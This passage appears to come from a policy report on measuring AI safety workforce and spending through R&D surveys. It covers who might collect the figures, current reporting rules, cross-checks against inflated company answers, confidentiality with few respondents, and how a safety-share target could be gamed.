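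Nonprofits can start such a survey soonest, and the Future of Life Institute has shown that some companies will answer a nonprofit's survey. The institute counts participation as one of the 37 indicators behind its grades, which gives companies a reason to respond but hasn't been enough to make them disclose staff numbers. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company that disagrees with the institute's views may not see it as a neutral recipient of internal figures.

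The companies could also collect the figures themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up a safety standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Such a body might get fuller answers from its founders than any outsider could. But companies that want to look good would be choosing the definition, and outsiders would have no way to check it.

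Splitting the work is probably the most practical approach. A university or an independent nonprofit could survey the safety organisations and university groups, most of which have little reason to refuse. Statistical offices could add a line or two on safety to the R&D forms that companies must already complete. Waiting for one body to do both would delay the survey of safety organisations and university groups, which is easier. Until company data are available, the published total should leave companies out or show them as a range.

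### What companies must report now

No AI law or code in force in late 2026 appears to require a company to report how many people work on safety or what it spends on them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give risk management enough staff, money and computing power, but doesn't ask them to publish the amounts.

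These rules do lead companies to publish more. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI released fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. But a framework can explain in detail who decides whether a model is safe to release without disclosing how many people work with that person.

The closest thing to a legal duty to report AI safety work is the duty to answer official R&D surveys. American companies that receive the form must report their R&D staff and spending, and British companies have a similar obligation, but neither group has to say what share is for safety. Adding that question would require official approval, but probably not a new law about AI.

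Stock market rules could help statisticians check the survey answers. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish audited accounts, and Anthropic has begun the process of going public. Accountants define R&D somewhat differently from the OECD, so the accounts and the survey wouldn't match exactly. But if the accounts showed $5 billion of R&D and the survey answer was $2 billion, the statistician would have good reason to ask the company about the difference.

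### Inflated answers

Companies have a motive to exaggerate how many safety staff they employ. The Future of Life Institute reports that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that do not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. A staff figure from a company's press office might be no more reliable.

A questionnaire can make exaggeration harder by asking for figures that can be checked against one another. Suppose a company reports 300 safety FTEs and spending of $30 million on safety R&D, including pay. If its researchers typically cost $500,000 each, $30 million would pay for at most 60 of them, so the reported 300 is implausible. Chip-hours provide another check, since a team of 300 that runs experiments on large models should use a lot of computing power.

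A careful company could inflate all its answers in proportion, and these checks would not detect it. The statistician could therefore choose ten of the company's safety projects at random and ask to see evidence of each one's original purpose. If three turn out to be ordinary product work, the total is overstated, but a sample of ten is too small to show by how much, since the true share of product work could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The main benefit may be that managers are less likely to inflate their answers if they know someone might ask for evidence.

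Confidentiality removes part of a company's motive to inflate its figure, because the company gets no credit for a higher number if the statistician publishes only a total for all companies. The statistician would publish an individual company's figure only with its consent, and readers should treat that figure with more caution than the total.

### Secret figures

Companies may object that even a staff number reveals too much. A rival that learns how a company divides its researchers can guess at its plans, and the OECD acknowledges that R&D spending reflects important strategic decisions. Statistical offices have handled this concern for decades by withholding any figure that would reveal one respondent's answer.

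Because there are so few large AI companies, publishing only a total may not keep each company's answer confidential. In the invented example, if the 400 FTEs came from three companies with 200, 150 and 50, the largest could subtract its own 200 and learn that the other two have 200 between them. If there were only two companies, each could calculate the other's answer exactly.

Even if the table omits the company line, anyone can work it out by subtracting 560 for safety organisations and 300 for universities from the published total of 1,260, which leaves 400. To prevent this, the statistician would have to hide a second line as well, or combine companies with safety organisations into a single figure of 960. Either choice would remove the number that many readers most want.

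A better solution is to include more companies in the group. With nine or ten respondents, readers can learn little about any one of them from the total, unless one is much larger than the rest. Publishing some companies' figures with their consent can undo this protection. If seven of nine agree to publish and the total for all nine is public, readers can work out the sum for the two that refused.

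Totals compiled from confidential answers also can't show whether a particular company has kept a promise. To check a pledge like OpenAI's, the company would have to publish its own figure, preferably audited. Statisticians can supply the definitions for that disclosure, but they can't publish what a company told them in confidence.

### A fast-moving field

An annual survey would always be somewhat out of date. If the field grows by 25% a year and the results for 31 December come out the following September, the field will be about 18% larger by then than the published figure. Readers can roughly adjust for this, as they do with R&D statistics, if the report prominently states the date its figures refer to.

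Change is fastest at the companies, so the statistician could ask them questions 2 and 3 every six months and leave the rest for the annual form. This pace is feasible, since the Future of Life Institute already publishes its index twice a year. More frequent surveys would add less for small organisations, where one person joining or leaving can look like a trend.

Changes in the work are a greater threat to the series. A kind of research that hardly exists in 2026 may occupy hundreds of people by 2029, and it may not fit the old questions well. The statistician should add a new line for it and keep the old lines unchanged, so that figures can still be compared from year to year. If the definition has to change, the survey should collect figures under both the old and new definitions for one year so that the two series can be linked.

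### When the share becomes a target

Once there is a figure for the safety share, someone will propose a minimum. The OECD lists target setting among the ordinary uses of R&D statistics, but its manual gives no advice on whether any particular target is a good one. A company under pressure to reach a target could relabel capability research as safety research. Reporting dual-purpose work on a separate line would partly expose this.

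A company could also raise its safety share by shrinking the denominator. If it has 50 safety researchers among 1,000 R&D staff, its share is 5%. Reclassifying 500 capability researchers as product engineers would double the share to 10% without any additional safety research. A table that lists both headcounts next to the percentage would make this change easy to see, while a ranking by percentage alone would hide it.

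A regulator that wants to enforce a minimum share should collect its own figures, with auditors and penalties, instead of using the survey. Companies answer statistical surveys more frankly when the answers can't be used against them. American law already allows officials to use a company's answers to the official R&D survey only for statistics.
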